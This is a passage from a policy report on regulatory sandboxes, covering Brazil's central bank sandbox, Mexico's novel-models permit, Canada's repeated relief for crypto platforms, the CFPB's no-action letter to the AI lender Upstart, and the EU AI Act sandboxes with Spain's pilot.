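The committee excluded some projects for the opposite reason, because they needed legislative changes that the bank could not make. If a lack of need also counted against a firm, as the report's summary implies, the range of suitable products was narrow, because an applicant had to need relief from rules, but only from those that the central bank or the National Monetary Council, which sets policy for the banking system, could relax.

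Officials also discussed whether customers would take admission to the sandbox as a sign of approval. Firms must tell customers that the product is experimental and that the central bank has not validated it. Admission also does not guarantee a licence afterwards. The warning probably matters more for Himov than for Itaú, whose customers already trust it with their money.

They also worried about unfair advantage. The bank assigned a monitoring group to each project and required final evaluations, which could show whether the benefit had spread beyond the firm that got the relief. But competitors can check this only if the bank publishes the results.

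The last worry was cost. The 2022 report estimates that the seven department heads spent 55 hours on the sandbox and the seven officials assisting them 93 hours. It is unclear whether these are totals or hours per person, so the combined estimate is either 148 hours (about three per application) or 1,036 hours (about 20 per application). Neither figure includes the legal reviews, the checks on money laundering and reputation, or about 20 meetings with applicants. The report gives no estimate of what firms spent on applying, so it doesn't show whether a start-up could afford to apply.

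### Whether the sandbox favoured large firms

Academic critics of the Brazilian sandbox argue that it mainly benefited well-funded firms and could entrench them in a concentrated market. Itaú and three other institutions made 57.8 percent of the country's loans in 2023. The critics also argue that a state that only relaxes rules lets private companies take the lead and gradually loses its own expertise. They would prefer the state to invest in technology and steer its development.

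The list of entrants gives the first charge some support. Three of the seven were large, and a fourth, Inco, was smaller but already had a lending licence. However, nobody has published how many of the 52 applicants were large. If a fifth were, large firms' share of the entrants was about double their share of the applicants, but if half were, it was slightly lower. The critics' evidence that paperwork burdens small firms more comes from the World Bank's work on other countries, so it makes the charge plausible but doesn't show what happened in Brazil.

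In February 2022 the committee approved the wind-down plans of JP Morgan and Mercado Pago but held back those of OTC and Inco. The central bank's reason was that it had not yet decided how to handle trades in credit notes, which would have delayed a large firm with the same product too. Even when a sandbox treats every applicant alike, a delay can favour firms with more money. JP Morgan can wait a year for an answer because it has other business, whereas a start-up with a single product has to keep paying salaries.

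The second charge, that the central bank has withdrawn from innovation, is harder to support. The bank rejected most applicants, set separate conditions for each firm it admitted and considered changes to four sets of conditions in August 2022. It had also built Pix, which Itaucard's product depended on. Since 2018 it has run a laboratory where companies develop prototypes without serving real customers.

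The critics have a stronger case when they say that the bank lacks a clear way of turning tests into general rules. One of the sandbox's official aims was to improve the bank's regulation and supervision, and the bank cannot show that it met that aim without saying what it learned.

### Later rules that resemble the tests

Two of the tested ideas later appeared in the central bank's plans. According to the law firm Machado Meyer, the bank's regulatory agenda for 2025 and 2026 includes Pix payments in instalments and Pix in escrow, where money is held until both sides have met their conditions. Itaucard had proposed something close to the instalment payments, and Iupi something close to the escrow. Machado Meyer does not mention the sandbox. As in Malaysia, the central bank could also have influenced what the firms proposed, because it had made Pix a priority theme before it chose any of them.

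The link to Himov is weaker. Since July 2025 a homeowner has been able to secure several loans with one property, as long as they total no more than 60 percent of its value. For loans to individuals, the lender may also require insurance against death, disability or damage to the home. Himov had also combined property-backed lending with insurance, but its customers were to repay everything at the end of the loan, which is a different change from allowing several loans on one property. Banco Central do Brasil's *RIG 2025* presents the new rule as a way to make property lending more efficient and does not connect it to Himov's test.

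### Mexico's permit for novel models

Mexico's 2018 fintech law created licences for electronic-payment firms, which run digital wallets, and for crowdfunding platforms. It also created the country's regulatory sandbox, a temporary permit for "novel models". According to Chambers, both new and licensed firms may apply if they cannot offer the product under existing licences without testing it first. The product must differ from what is on the market, benefit customers and be ready to operate with a limited number of them. The permit lasts up to two years and can be extended once, by a year. The authorities may also grant limited exemptions from the rules. When the permit expires, the firm must get full authorisation or leave the market.

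El Cronista, a business newspaper, reported the central bank's count of applications under the law between 2018 and October 2025.

| Type of permission | Applications | Granted | Share granted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic payments | 134 | 62 | 46% |
| Crowdfunding | 55 | 27 | 49% |
| Novel models | 9 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 198 | 89 | 45% |

The result for novel models is unlikely to be chance. If the nine had the same chance of success as the other applicants, all of them would fail about once in 300 times. Some of the nine may still be waiting for a decision. The authorities had decided only 139 of the 198 cases, and the published figures do not show how many of those were novel models. Chambers confirmed in March 2026 that no firm had received sandbox approval.

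The comparison with ordinary licences is also a little unfair, because 46 of the 89 successful applicants were already in business when the law took effect and benefited from a transitional rule. They had a track record to show the authorities, while the novel-model permit is meant for products without one.

### Why approvals and demand were so low

Chambers blames the lack of approvals on cautious regulators, strict documentation requirements and an opaque evaluation process. The banking and securities commission, the central bank and the finance ministry decide together. Arturo Betancourt, a financial regulation lawyer, told El Cronista that the central bank looks at whether a model is financially and legally viable and has adequate technology, controls and risk management. Those criteria are sensible for a full licence, but using them for a sandbox can be circular, because the firm has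 to prove in advance some of what the trial is supposed to test.

These obstacles explain rejections better than they explain why only nine firms applied in more than seven years. There seems to be no survey of the firms that stayed away, but the permit's terms would discourage many of them. An applicant has to finish its product before knowing whether it may sell it, and because no application has been approved, it has no successful example to follow. If admitted, it has at most three years to obtain full authorisation.

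That deadline is a particular problem for a product that fits no existing licence. Moneto, the Kenyan savings-app company, got its licence five years after entering the sandbox. Under Mexico's terms, it would have had to leave the market after three. The deadline prevents the open-ended permissions that gave some Kenyan firms an advantage, but it puts the whole risk of slow rule-making on the firm, which has no control over the timetable.

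Firms also have easier ways into the market than the sandbox. Chambers notes that many Mexican fintech companies partner with licensed institutions, stick to unregulated activities, or operate in legal grey areas. Lenders there already use alternative data and AI to assess people without a credit history. The trader lender might therefore find a partner or register as a non-bank lender instead of applying for a sandbox permit. Many firms seem to prefer operating in a grey area to applying, even though Mexican law does not recognise no-action letters and they therefore have no written promise that the authorities will leave them alone.

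Mexico has nevertheless learned something about harm from the firms it licensed in the ordinary way. Mexico Business News' *Mexico Fintech Sector Authorizations Reach 89 Under Fintech Law* (2026) reports that crowdfunding loans had an average default rate of 8.4 percent, weighted by size, and that the rate exceeded 30 percent at some platforms. Kenya's regulator has never published a default rate for the crowdfunding platform it tested. Mexico's reporting requirement for all licensed platforms gave the public more safety information than Kenya's sandbox did, but only after the platforms had opened to investors generally.

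### Who can afford to enter

Brazil attracted 52 applications in four weeks and Mexico nine in seven years, so Latin American firms do not simply lack interest in sandboxes. Brazil's call had a deadline, a list of themes and a promised number of places. An unsuitable applicant wasted only some paperwork and a few months. In Mexico, a firm had to present a finished product to three authorities that had never approved an application.

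Large companies such as Mercado Pago can choose between these routes. In Brazil, Mercado Pago used the sandbox to add one service to a business it already ran. Chambers expects that it may enter Mexico's regulated banking sector during 2026, following the digital banks Revolut and Nu, which have obtained banking licences. Mexico's sandbox has little to offer companies that can pay for a full licence, because they have little need of a temporary permit. It also does little for start-ups that cannot pay for a full licence, because the permit gives them only a few years.

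Lower entry requirements would help small firms, but some of the requirements protect customers. Brazil could hardly have let the six projects that failed its money-laundering check handle deposits. It could have saved the others time, without risk to anyone, by settling some questions before it opened applications, such as whether firms needed relief and how it would monitor trades in credit notes. Seventeen months after applications closed, none of the seven was known to have served a customer. An AI developer that waited that long would probably be testing a different model from the one in its application.

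Mexican firms want broader changes than an easier sandbox. In November 2025, industry representatives told regulators that the 2018 law no longer suited the market, according to Mexico Business News. They want faster licensing and a longer list of permitted activities. These changes would help every firm that qualifies, including those that could never last through a two-year test.

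## Canadian crypto platforms and an American AI lender: what became of the relief

Mexico's fintech law would end any sandbox permit after three years at most. Canada's securities regulators have instead kept renewing the temporary relief they first gave a crypto trading platform in 2020. They publish decisions for each firm, so outsiders can follow one company's relief over the years, which is possible with few emerging-market records. American officials left a similar public record on Upstart, a lender that scored borrowers with machine learning and unconventional data. Upstart is the closest real counterpart to the trader lender.

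### Temporary relief in its sixth year

Each Canadian province and territory has its own securities regulator, and they coordinate through the Canadian Securities Administrators (CSA). A customer who buys Bitcoin on a trading platform often gets a claim on the platform instead of the coins, and the regulators treat that claim as a security or a derivative. Without relief, the platform would have to file a prospectus, the detailed disclosure document that companies publish before selling securities to the public.

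Wealthsimple, an online investment company, became the first platform to get relief through the CSA's sandbox, in August 2020. The relief was time-limited and covered only Bitcoin and Ether, according to Stikeman Elliott's *Wealthsimple Digital Assets Inc. becomes Canada's first registered crypto asset platform*. The next platform on the CSA's list of decisions, Coinberry, got relief in August 2021, so Wealthsimple was the only approved platform for a year. In March 2021 the regulators published guidance that opened an "interim approach" to other platforms. The law firm Torys (2022) counted nine that had registered and received relief under it by that autumn.

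The regulators still use the interim approach. In November 2021, they gave Fidelity Clearing Canada, which trades and holds crypto-assets for institutions, a time-limited exemption from the prospectus requirement. They replaced the exemption in 2022 and extended it in 2024. In April 2026, *In the Matter of Fidelity Clearing Canada ULC* (2026) extended it for another four years. If that decision runs its full term, the temporary relief will have lasted more than eight years. In Brazil, extensions may only have made up for late starts, but Fidelity's relief covered a business already operating.

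### Sarro's study of the platforms

In *Sandbox Fictions* (2025), Sarro, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, asked whether sandboxes bring consumers better products or weaken their protection. He chose Canadian crypto platforms as a case study because sandboxes there had a long enough track record to examine. He looked at the legal tools regulators used before firms entered a sandbox, while they were in it and after they left.

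The regulators used their existing powers to waive or modify rules for individual firms in the sandbox, and they kept using those powers long after the platforms had nominally left it. Sarro counted 19 platforms operating under individual waivers and concluded that the sandbox and ordinary regulation had blended into each other.

The practice has continued since his study. FCNB's *Registered Crypto Asset Trading Platforms*, the New Brunswick regulator's list, includes 12 platforms registered in the province, all with individual relief. One of them, Webull, received a time-limited decision as recently as June 2026. In August and September 2026, according to the Financial and Consumer Affairs Authority of Saskatchewan's *2026 Exemptions* (2026), five platforms received separate decisions that each exempted trading in the cryptocurrency Solana from certain investment limits. Saskatchewan published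 the decision for Netcoins four weeks after the other four. Under a general rule, a single amendment would have let every platform use the change on the same day.

Sarro also found that terms sometimes differed between platforms without public explanation, and that the written terms did not always match what the regulators expected in practice. His example is stablecoins, crypto tokens designed to hold the value of an ordinary currency. *CSA ramps up crypto crackdown with new deadline for unregistered trading platforms* (Brownell, 2023) reported that in February 2023 the CSA gave unregistered platforms 30 days to sign commitments that included a ban on offering stablecoins without consent. Yet regulators tolerated stablecoin trading during 2023 and 2024, despite public statements suggesting that it broke the platforms' terms. The platforms already had relief from the general law, and the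 regulators then apparently left a condition of that relief unenforced, which is forbearance regardless of what they learned in the meantime.

A sandbox should help a regulator notice a new risk before it hurts many people. Sarro found that Canadian regulators mostly acted on a risk when it resembled one they knew from traditional securities markets, or after it had caused enough harm to draw public attention to their inaction. The timing of the 2023 commitments fits the second pattern, since the CSA signalled them in December 2022, a month after FTX, a large foreign crypto exchange, collapsed.

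The regulators did better on the risk that a platform's managers would steal or lose clients' money, which Sarro credits them with reducing. This risk was familiar from stockbroking, and the 2019 collapse of the Canadian platform QuadrigaCX had already shown the harm it could cause. The standard terms require a platform to keep at least 80 percent of clients' crypto-assets with an approved outside custodian, according to Mondaq's *Crypto custody compliance*.

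The study covers one industry in one country, so it cannot show whether the regulators would have reacted sooner or later without a sandbox. But they had several years of close contact with the platforms and still did not act early on unfamiliar risks.

### The regulators' side

The regulators say they granted the relief so that platforms could operate under supervision, with requirements that fit their business. After QuadrigaCX failed, the Ontario Securities Commission (OSC) warned in *Regulatory takeaways* that many platforms had not registered and claimed they did not have to. If the regulators had insisted on a prospectus, more platforms might have avoided supervision.

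Regulators also get information from the firms they grant relief. Fidelity must report complaints, fraud and cybersecurity incidents every quarter, including any harm to clients. It must also supply anonymised figures for each account, including the client's gains and losses, and, on request, further data that could help develop Canada's rules on crypto trading. From the account figures, the regulators can work out what share of Fidelity's clients have lost money and how much, the kind of figure that India and Kenya never published. The Fidelity decision does not include the regulators' conclusions from the data.

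The OSC has also checked whether firms follow their terms. In December 2024 it published a review of how six platforms identified customers, judged whether an account was appropriate for them and applied investment limits, according to Mondaq's *Best practices from the Ontario Securities Commission*.

Canada has begun to adopt general rules in neighbouring areas. Five of the 13 firms on the CSA's list of former sandbox entrants managed crypto funds, and the regulators have since amended their general rules to cover public crypto funds, according to the CSA's *Canadian securities regulators publish amendments pertaining to investment funds*. The federal parliament passed an act on stablecoins in March 2026. According to the Canada Gazette's *Stablecoin Regulations* (2026), the act will require issuers other than banks and similar institutions to register with the Bank of Canada, hold reserves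 worth at least as much as their coins, and redeem the coins at full value. The government published draft regulations in October, and the act cannot take effect until the government completes them.

The trading platforms are moving under the Canadian Investment Regulatory Organization (CIRO), the investment industry's self-regulatory body. CIRO's *Proposed Crypto Trading Platform Regulation Fee Model* (2026) anticipates that most will have registered by April 2028. Member platforms follow common rules, though CIRO's new custody framework for them is also interim. Under the proposal, they would pay a minimum fee of 50,000 to 100,000 Canadian dollars a year, with a lower first-year fee for some small newcomers.

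The regulators still settle questions that matter to the whole market through decisions about single firms. In November 2026 they granted Wealthsimple an exemption to offer stablecoins whose issuers had not filed paperwork with them, provided that the issuers were Canadian financial institutions. The decision names CADD, a Canadian-dollar stablecoin that Wealthsimple itself backs. *Securities regulators just gave a Wealthsimple-backed stablecoin a major leg up* (Brownell, 2026) reported that CADD was the first to get this treatment, and that Wealthsimple's chief legal officer expected it to reassure businesses about using the coin. A CSA spokesperson confirmed the exemption's broader position that financial institutions need not register as dealers or file a prospectus to issue stablecoins.

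Tailored relief made sense in 2020, when nobody knew which terms would work. It is harder to defend as an experiment now that the regulators use a standard form, because a regulator that can write standard terms for a dozen platforms probably knows enough to write a rule. The best argument for waiting is that crypto products keep changing and an early rule could be wrong for years. Regulators can meet that objection without renewing relief indefinitely, for example by granting a second extension only if they publish a draft rule or explain what they still need to find out. Sarro also asks when regulators should have to replace individual waivers with general rules.

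### Upstart's no-action letter

Upstart runs an online platform on which banks make personal and car loans. Its model used ordinary credit data along with applicants' education and employment history. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans American lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex and age. A model can disadvantage one group without using race as an input, for example if the college a person attended is closely linked to race.

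In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that enforces this law, issued its first no-action letter, to Upstart. The letter was to last three years, according to Mondaq's *CFPB issues no-action letter to alternative credit lending platform*, and did not bind courts or other agencies. In return, Upstart followed a confidential plan for managing the model's risks and reported regularly on its lending. The CFPB said the reports would reduce the risk to consumers and help it understand the technology's effects.

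The test used Upstart's own applicants to compare the company's actual model with a hypothetical one that used only traditional credit data and no machine learning. Upstart had to find out whether its model approved more people or offered them cheaper loans, and whether it produced larger gaps by race, ethnicity, sex or age than the traditional model. If the gaps were larger, Upstart would examine whether people from different groups with the same predicted risk defaulted at the same rate.

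After 22 months, two CFPB officials published highlights of the results in *An update on credit access and the Bureau's first No-Action Letter* (Ficklin and Watkins, 2019). They reported that Upstart's model approved 27 percent more applicants than the traditional model, at average interest rates 16 percent lower, so an average rate of 20 percent would have fallen to 16.8 percent. Approvals rose by 23 to 29 percent in every racial, ethnic and sex group tested. Upstart's model approved applicants with middling credit scores, between 620 and 660, about twice as often.

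Upstart produced all these numbers. The CFPB said it had not separately replicated the analyses and was not endorsing the company. Upstart had also validated the traditional model, by testing it for discrimination, which matters because a weak comparison model would have made the new one look better.

Even if the figures are right, the lower average rate does not show what any one borrower saved, because the two models approved different sets of people. Applicants earning less than $50,000 were only 13 percent more likely to be approved, about half the overall gain, so better-paid applicants gained more than the average. The results also combine the effects of the new data and of machine learning, so a regulator could not tell from them which of the two had helped.

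In the fairness tests, minority, female and older applicants faced no gaps large enough to require further analysis under the plan. But Upstart measured its model against the traditional one, so a model no worse than ordinary lending could pass. The published results also omit default rates. Upstart approved another 27 people for every 100 the traditional model would have approved, and a regulator concerned about harm would want to know how many of those 27 fell behind on their loans. Upstart would have had this information, because it was arranging real loans.

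Still, Upstart's test, like Singapore's test of PolicyPal, was better designed to find harm than most tests that fintech sandboxes have publicly described. Neither the 2019 post nor the CFPB's later announcement about the letter links the results to any rule change.

### Renewal and an early end

The CFPB issued Upstart a second letter on 30 November 2020, this time for 36 months. According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB issues order terminating Upstart no-action letter* (2022), the agency would not bring a case against Upstart under the fair-lending law over the model the letter covered while the letter was in force. In 2021 Upstart's partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion. A typical sandbox would have capped a test at a tiny fraction of that, so any fault in the model could have affected far more people than a fault in a sandbox test.

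The second letter required Upstart to tell the CFPB about significant changes to the model before making them. On 13 April 2022, Upstart gave notice that it wanted to add many new variables. The CFPB said it needed enough time to evaluate them rigorously. Upstart responded by asking the agency to end the letter, which it did on 8 June, about halfway through its term.

This confirms the usual account that Upstart gave up its protection to change the model without prior review. It had good reason to want speed. Orrick's *CFPB grants financial services company's request to end no action letter* (2022) reports that Upstart wanted to keep its models accurate during significant economic change. A model trained in good times can underestimate how many borrowers will default in bad ones, and a delay in updating it would then leave people with loans they cannot repay.

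The new variables may not have been the only reason. *CFPB Terminates Upstart No-Action Letter on Request* (Manas, 2022) reports that Upstart also cited changing priorities at the CFPB. The agency's language had become less welcoming. In 2019 it encouraged lenders to find innovative ways to widen access to credit, but in 2022 it called the letter "special regulatory treatment" and put "artificial intelligence" in quotation marks. If the CFPB no longer welcomed such letters, it may have been less inclined to hurry a review, and Upstart may have valued the agency's promise less.

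When the letter ended, Upstart was again exposed to enforcement, but it no longer had to give the CFPB advance notice of changes, so the regulator lost a source of learning. Canadian crypto platforms have provided information in exchange for relief for years, because they cannot easily do business without their exemptions. Upstart could lend without its letter, so it could give the letter up when the conditions became inconvenient.

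### Relief for a model that keeps changing

The 2019 results covered the models Upstart had used up to then, so they could not show how a model with many new variables would treat the same applicants. One new variable can change who gets a loan, even if the company and the product stay the same. A regulator that grants relief for a particular version of a model therefore has to decide what happens to the relief when the developer replaces that version.

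If the relief covers only the tested version, the developer must stop improving the model or give up its protection. Extending the relief automatically to later versions would excuse systems that the regulator has never examined. Reviewing every significant change avoids both problems but may be too slow. If a lender updates its model every month and each review takes eight weeks, the lender will have two newer versions ready by the time the regulator approves one.

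Canada's approach to changes would not solve this. Fidelity must give ten days' notice of material changes to its systems or business model, but the notice condition does not require it to wait for approval. That can work for custody, because an outside company still holds the clients' coins after the platform changes its software. An AI lender's software determines who gets credit and at what price, so the regulator may need to examine the change itself.

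Regulators could also attach relief to measured results instead of a version of the model. Malaysia's error limit for remote identity checks works roughly like this. A lender's relief could depend on keeping approval gaps between groups and default rates below agreed limits, and end automatically if the lender exceeds them.

Approval gaps would show up within weeks, but defaults take much longer. A lender that updates its model every month could replace it several times before anyone knew whether the first version's borrowers had repaid. The regulator would need the lender to record which version approved each loan, and would probably have to limit how many loans a new version could approve until the first repayments came in.

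## The European Union's AI Act sandboxes

The European Union's AI sandboxes excuse firms from very little, so what should happen to relief when a model changes is a smaller problem there. The sandboxes are part of the AI Act, a 2024 law whose strictest general requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that scores borrowers or ranks job applicants. Before selling such a system, the developer must show that it meets requirements on risk management, data, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Articles 57 to 60 provide for sandboxes where regulators help firms prepare to meet these requirements, and for real-world tests outside the sandboxes.

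Most fintech sandboxes dealt with laws that predated the product, so a test could show that an old rule did not suit a new lender. Ahern (2025), in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*, points out that the EU attached its sandboxes to a law written specifically for AI. These sandboxes mainly test whether a new product meets a new rule. Regulators can still learn from the results, since nobody has much experience of applying these requirements, but a test of compliance is less likely to reveal that a requirement is wrong.

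### From the plan to the exit report

If the trader lender offered its phone-record scoring in the EU, the system would count as high-risk because it judges people's creditworthiness. Article 57 requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox, which it may run jointly with other countries. The lender could choose whether to apply, and the authority would have three months to decide on its application.

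The lender and the authority then agree on a sandbox plan, which can cover developing, training and testing the system for a limited time before the lender puts it on the market. If the lender wants to try the system on real borrowers, the plan must include that test. Other regulators take part when the product falls within their remit, so a credit-scoring test would involve the data protection authority and probably the financial supervisor.

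The authority gives guidance throughout and keeps its ordinary supervisory powers. According to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024), the firm must adequately reduce any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that the test reveals. If it cannot, the authority may suspend the test or remove the firm from the sandbox, temporarily or permanently.

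When a firm finishes in the sandbox, the authority writes an exit report on the activities, results and lessons. The firm can also request written proof of what it completed successfully, according to Article 57(7) as reproduced by Blue Note Logic. It can use both documents in its conformity assessment, the check a high-risk system must pass before sale. Assessors must take them "positively into account" and speed up the procedure to a reasonable extent, but the documents do not certify that the system complies.

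The exit report can be published only if both the firm and the authority agree, and the Commission can read it only if the firm agrees. But each authority must publish an annual report, or a summary of it, on its sandbox's results, incidents and lessons, with any recommendations for revising the Act. On paper, this is a stronger duty to share what went wrong than the Indian or Kenyan regulators have. Brazil's record suggests, though, that authorities may not report every year even when required to.

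### What the Act relaxes

The Act relaxes the consequences of breaking some rules more than the rules themselves.

| Obligation | Position in a sandbox |
|---|---|
| Requirements for high-risk systems | Unchanged: the firm must meet them before sale |
| Conformity assessment | Still compulsory, though the exit report may speed it up |
| Prohibited uses of AI | Still prohibited |
| Fines under the AI Act | None if the firm keeps to the plan and terms and follows the authority's guidance in good faith |
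| Fines under other laws | None if the authority responsible for that law helped supervise the system and gave guidance on compliance |
| Liability for damage to other people | Unchanged: the firm pays |
| Limits on reusing personal data | Relaxed for some systems that serve the public interest |

The protection from fines resembles the FCA's individual guidance, which also shielded a firm that followed it. Under Article 57(12), as reproduced on the legal website activeMind.legal, the protection can extend to other laws. For example, if the data protection authority helps supervise the lender's test and advises it on compliance, the authority cannot later fine the lender under data protection law for following that advice. A borrower who suffers damage can still sue. The protection mainly helps a firm that has made an honest mistake or received bad advice.

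Researchers disagree about whether an authority may waive legal requirements for sandbox participants. Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues write in *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025) that it may grant temporary exemptions, for example from documentation or logging duties, if fundamental rights are not at risk. Ahern writes that a sandbox cannot relax legal rules. The wording of the Act favours Ahern. Article 57 contains no general power to waive a requirement, and authorities may use their discretion to support innovation only "within the limits of the relevant law", according to the text reproduced by Prighter, a compliance company.

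The clearest exception is Article 59, which lets developers in a sandbox reuse personal data collected for another purpose, something EU law normally restricts. They may use the data only to build systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health, transport, energy and public administration. They must show that anonymous or artificial data would not be adequate, keep the data in an isolated environment and delete it afterwards. They may not use the processing to make decisions about the people concerned. A hospital developing software to detect cancer might qualify, but a company developing a commercial credit-scoring system almost certainly would not.

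Developers can use sensitive data to find bias without entering a sandbox. Amendments to the Act in July 2026 extended an existing permission to more developers and users of AI, provided that other data would not work and that they protect the sensitive data and later delete it. This could matter a lot for a test like Upstart's, because a lender cannot compare approval rates between ethnic groups without some information about applicants' ethnicity.

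Developers of high-risk systems can also test on real people outside a sandbox. Article 60 allows this under an approved plan for up to six months, with one extension of the same length. Participants generally have to give informed consent, and the developer must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. Requiring consent may produce an unusual group of test customers, a risk the FCA had wanted to avoid but the EU accepted in exchange for more protection.

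*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which contains the July amendments, widened this route to products such as medical devices. It also let member states set up similar schemes for AI in products such as cars and aircraft. With more ways to test outside a sandbox, firms have less reason to enter one unless they want advice or protection from fines.

### A new deadline and unfinished rules

The Act originally required every member state to have a working sandbox by 2 August 2026, but the amendments moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. They also postponed the requirements for high-risk AI, to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026).

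A country that opens its sandbox on the last permitted day will therefore give a credit-scoring firm only four months to prepare for the rules, whereas Spain's pilot took 14 months. Under the original timetable, the firm would have had no time, because the sandboxes and the rules were due on the same day. The first annual report from a sandbox that opens at the deadline will not be due until August 2028, eight months after the hiring and credit rules take effect.

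The Commission still has to set common rules on who can enter, how tests run and how they end. It published a draft in December 2025 and took comments until 13 January, according to its *Regulatory Sandboxes* notice. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation* reports that the draft gives small firms priority and free entry but lets authorities recover costs from larger ones. In April 2026 the Commission had yet to adopt the draft, and countries had to design their sandboxes on their own, according to *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament (Marcelin, 2026). The July amendments added to what the rules must cover, including the role of data protection authorities. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final version by early December.

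The latest full count of working sandboxes dates from mid-2025, when Ahern found that only Spain had one. Five countries were setting one up, four had said they would, and 16 had announced no plans, which leaves one of the 27 unaccounted for. Marcelin was still citing these figures in April 2026, though other countries may have opened sandboxes since the count. Spain's pilot, the only sandbox with a documented result, closed in June 2026, before the Act's sandbox articles took effect.

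### Who entered Spain's pilot

Spain opened its call for applications in December 2024, with room for 12 high-risk systems. Applicants had to be based in Spain, or be based elsewhere in the EU and have a link to a company in Spain, according to the law firm ECIJA (2024). The government had received 44 applications by the end of January 2025. It accepted 27 percent of them, about the same share as India's central bank had shortlisted, and said it had chosen the systems for their variety. The list below comes from *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025), by Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation.

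| Field | Developer | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena | Scores people's credit from their bank transactions |
| Essential services | A Galician technology research centre | Processes transcripts of emergency calls |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Checks buyers' ages at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Recognises faces in crowds |
| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranks applicants for vacancies on the job site InfoJobs |
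| Employment | Shakers | Matches freelancers with projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Detects incidents in transport networks |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix | Protects data flows in electricity metering |
| Machinery | Airbus | Answers operators' questions about work instructions |
| Medical devices | Bit&Brain | Helps treat sleep problems with data from wearable devices |
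| Medical devices | Tucuvi | Monitors patients through automated phone calls |
| Diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates the risk of diseases such as diabetes |

The entrants ranged from start-ups to Airbus. The ministry expected up to 18 small and medium-sized companies and six start-ups at the first meeting, including one French organisation. A system's developer and its users could enter together as one participant, which probably explains how 12 systems could involve so many companies. In its 2026 announcement, the ministry attributed the 44 applications to the same 18 companies and six start-ups, apparently by mistake.

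Choosing varied systems was a sensible way to find out how the Act's requirements apply in different fields. But Spain had at most two systems of any kind, so there was little to compare, as in Lithuania's blockchain sandbox. The two most similar systems ranked people for work. The government could have run the same invented CVs through both and checked whether changing only the name or sex altered the ranking.

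### What Spain tested and what came out of it

The pilot began in April 2025. Officials and advisers first trained the firms in their legal obligations, then helped them analyse and adapt their systems, and finally checked compliance. In *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation reported that 11 of the 12 systems finished and that their developers received diplomas in June 2026. It did not say which system dropped out or why.

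Spain's completion rate of 92 percent is far above India's 57 percent and Kenya's 56 percent, but finishing did not give firms the same benefit. In Kenya, firms that passed could keep serving customers under the regulator's permission. Firms in Spain gained no new permission, because the high-risk requirements did not yet apply and they had needed no relief from them to operate. The ministry also does not mention trials on new users in its descriptions of the pilot, though some of the products probably had users already. The pilot looks more like a long course of compliance advice than a fintech regulatory sandbox.

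The pilot's main product was a set of technical guides to the high-risk requirements, which Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) published in December 2025, while the pilot was still running. Any developer can use the guides, so the 32 unsuccessful applicants got something from the programme too. The guides are also useful because Europe's technical standards for the Act are late. The ministry hoped they would influence those standards and later EU rules.

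This is regulatory learning if the work with the 12 systems changed what the guides recommend. The ministry says the pilot helped develop and improve the guides, but it had promised them before the work began. Spain's case therefore has the same weakness as the Malaysian and Thai ones. The best evidence would be a comparison of the first drafts with the final guides, showing which advice had proved impractical and for which kind of system.

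The pilot is linked to legal change only in the rules for sandboxes. In May 2026 the Spanish government approved an AI bill that would let sectoral regulators create more sandboxes and would require authorities that protect fundamental rights to take part. The ministry presents this as building on the pilot, but does not credit the pilot with changing any requirement for AI developers. The European Union gave other reasons for its own amendments, mainly late standards, slow preparations in member states and consultations with those affected.

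The ministry's announcements do not report safety results, such as how often Herta's software matched an innocent passer-by to someone on a watch list, whether Tucuvi's calls missed signs that a patient was getting worse, or how many of Dedomena's approved borrowers defaulted. The officials who checked compliance may have seen some of these figures, but a hospital or bank choosing a similar product learns from the announcements only that 11 systems completed the programme.

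The problem of changing models remains even without regulatory relief. Airbus's assistant, for example, relied on Gemini, which Google can update. Authorities should therefore use the exit reports that the Act now requires to record which version they examined and which changes call for a new test.

### Capacity, coordination and attractiveness

Ahern identifies three problems that could undermine the sandboxes. The first is capacity. About 70 percent of EU countries already had a fintech sandbox in 2024, but their financial supervisors dealt with one industry. An AI authority may have to judge a medical device and a hiring tool in the same month, and consider discrimination as well as physical safety. It also has to advise firms on the law it will later enforce against them, a conflict like the one that worried German financial supervisors.

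Spain's pilot suggests how much work running a sandbox takes. Sandboxes under the Act are meant to keep up with demand, whereas the pilot had a fixed number of places. At its pace of 12 systems in 14 months, working through all 44 applications would have taken more than four years. Some applicants may have been unsuitable, and later rounds should go faster now that the guides exist. Even so, a small country with a few officials may have to choose between long queues and shallow tests. It could share a sandbox with its neighbours, which the Act allows.

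Coordination is the second problem. All 27 countries apply the same Act, but one authority might accept a bias test that another considers inadequate. Ahern warns that firms could shop around for the most lenient sandbox. Admission rules like Spain's make this harder, though a foreign firm can get around them by finding a local partner. There is no evidence yet that firms have done this, because they have had only one sandbox to choose from. The greater risk for now may be that authorities disagree in good faith, and a firm that followed one authority's advice faces objections from another when it sells the product elsewhere.

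The third problem is that firms might stay away. They may worry about revealing trade secrets to a regulator, and they get neither an exemption during the test nor a presumption of conformity after it. Firms get that presumption by following "harmonised standards", technical standards that the EU has officially recognised. Authorities presume that a system built to such a standard meets the requirements the standard covers. Ahern argues that a firm that can follow one may find this route more appealing than a sandbox.

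The 44 applications to Spain's pilot are some evidence against this worry, particularly compared with the nine that Mexico's sandbox received in more than seven years. The Spanish firms applied even though the pilot offered them little besides advice. But they applied when standards were missing and a demanding law seemed about 18 months away. Demand could fall once the standards arrive. That would not necessarily be a failure, because the remaining applicants would be firms whose products do not fit the standards, and regulators have the most to learn from them.

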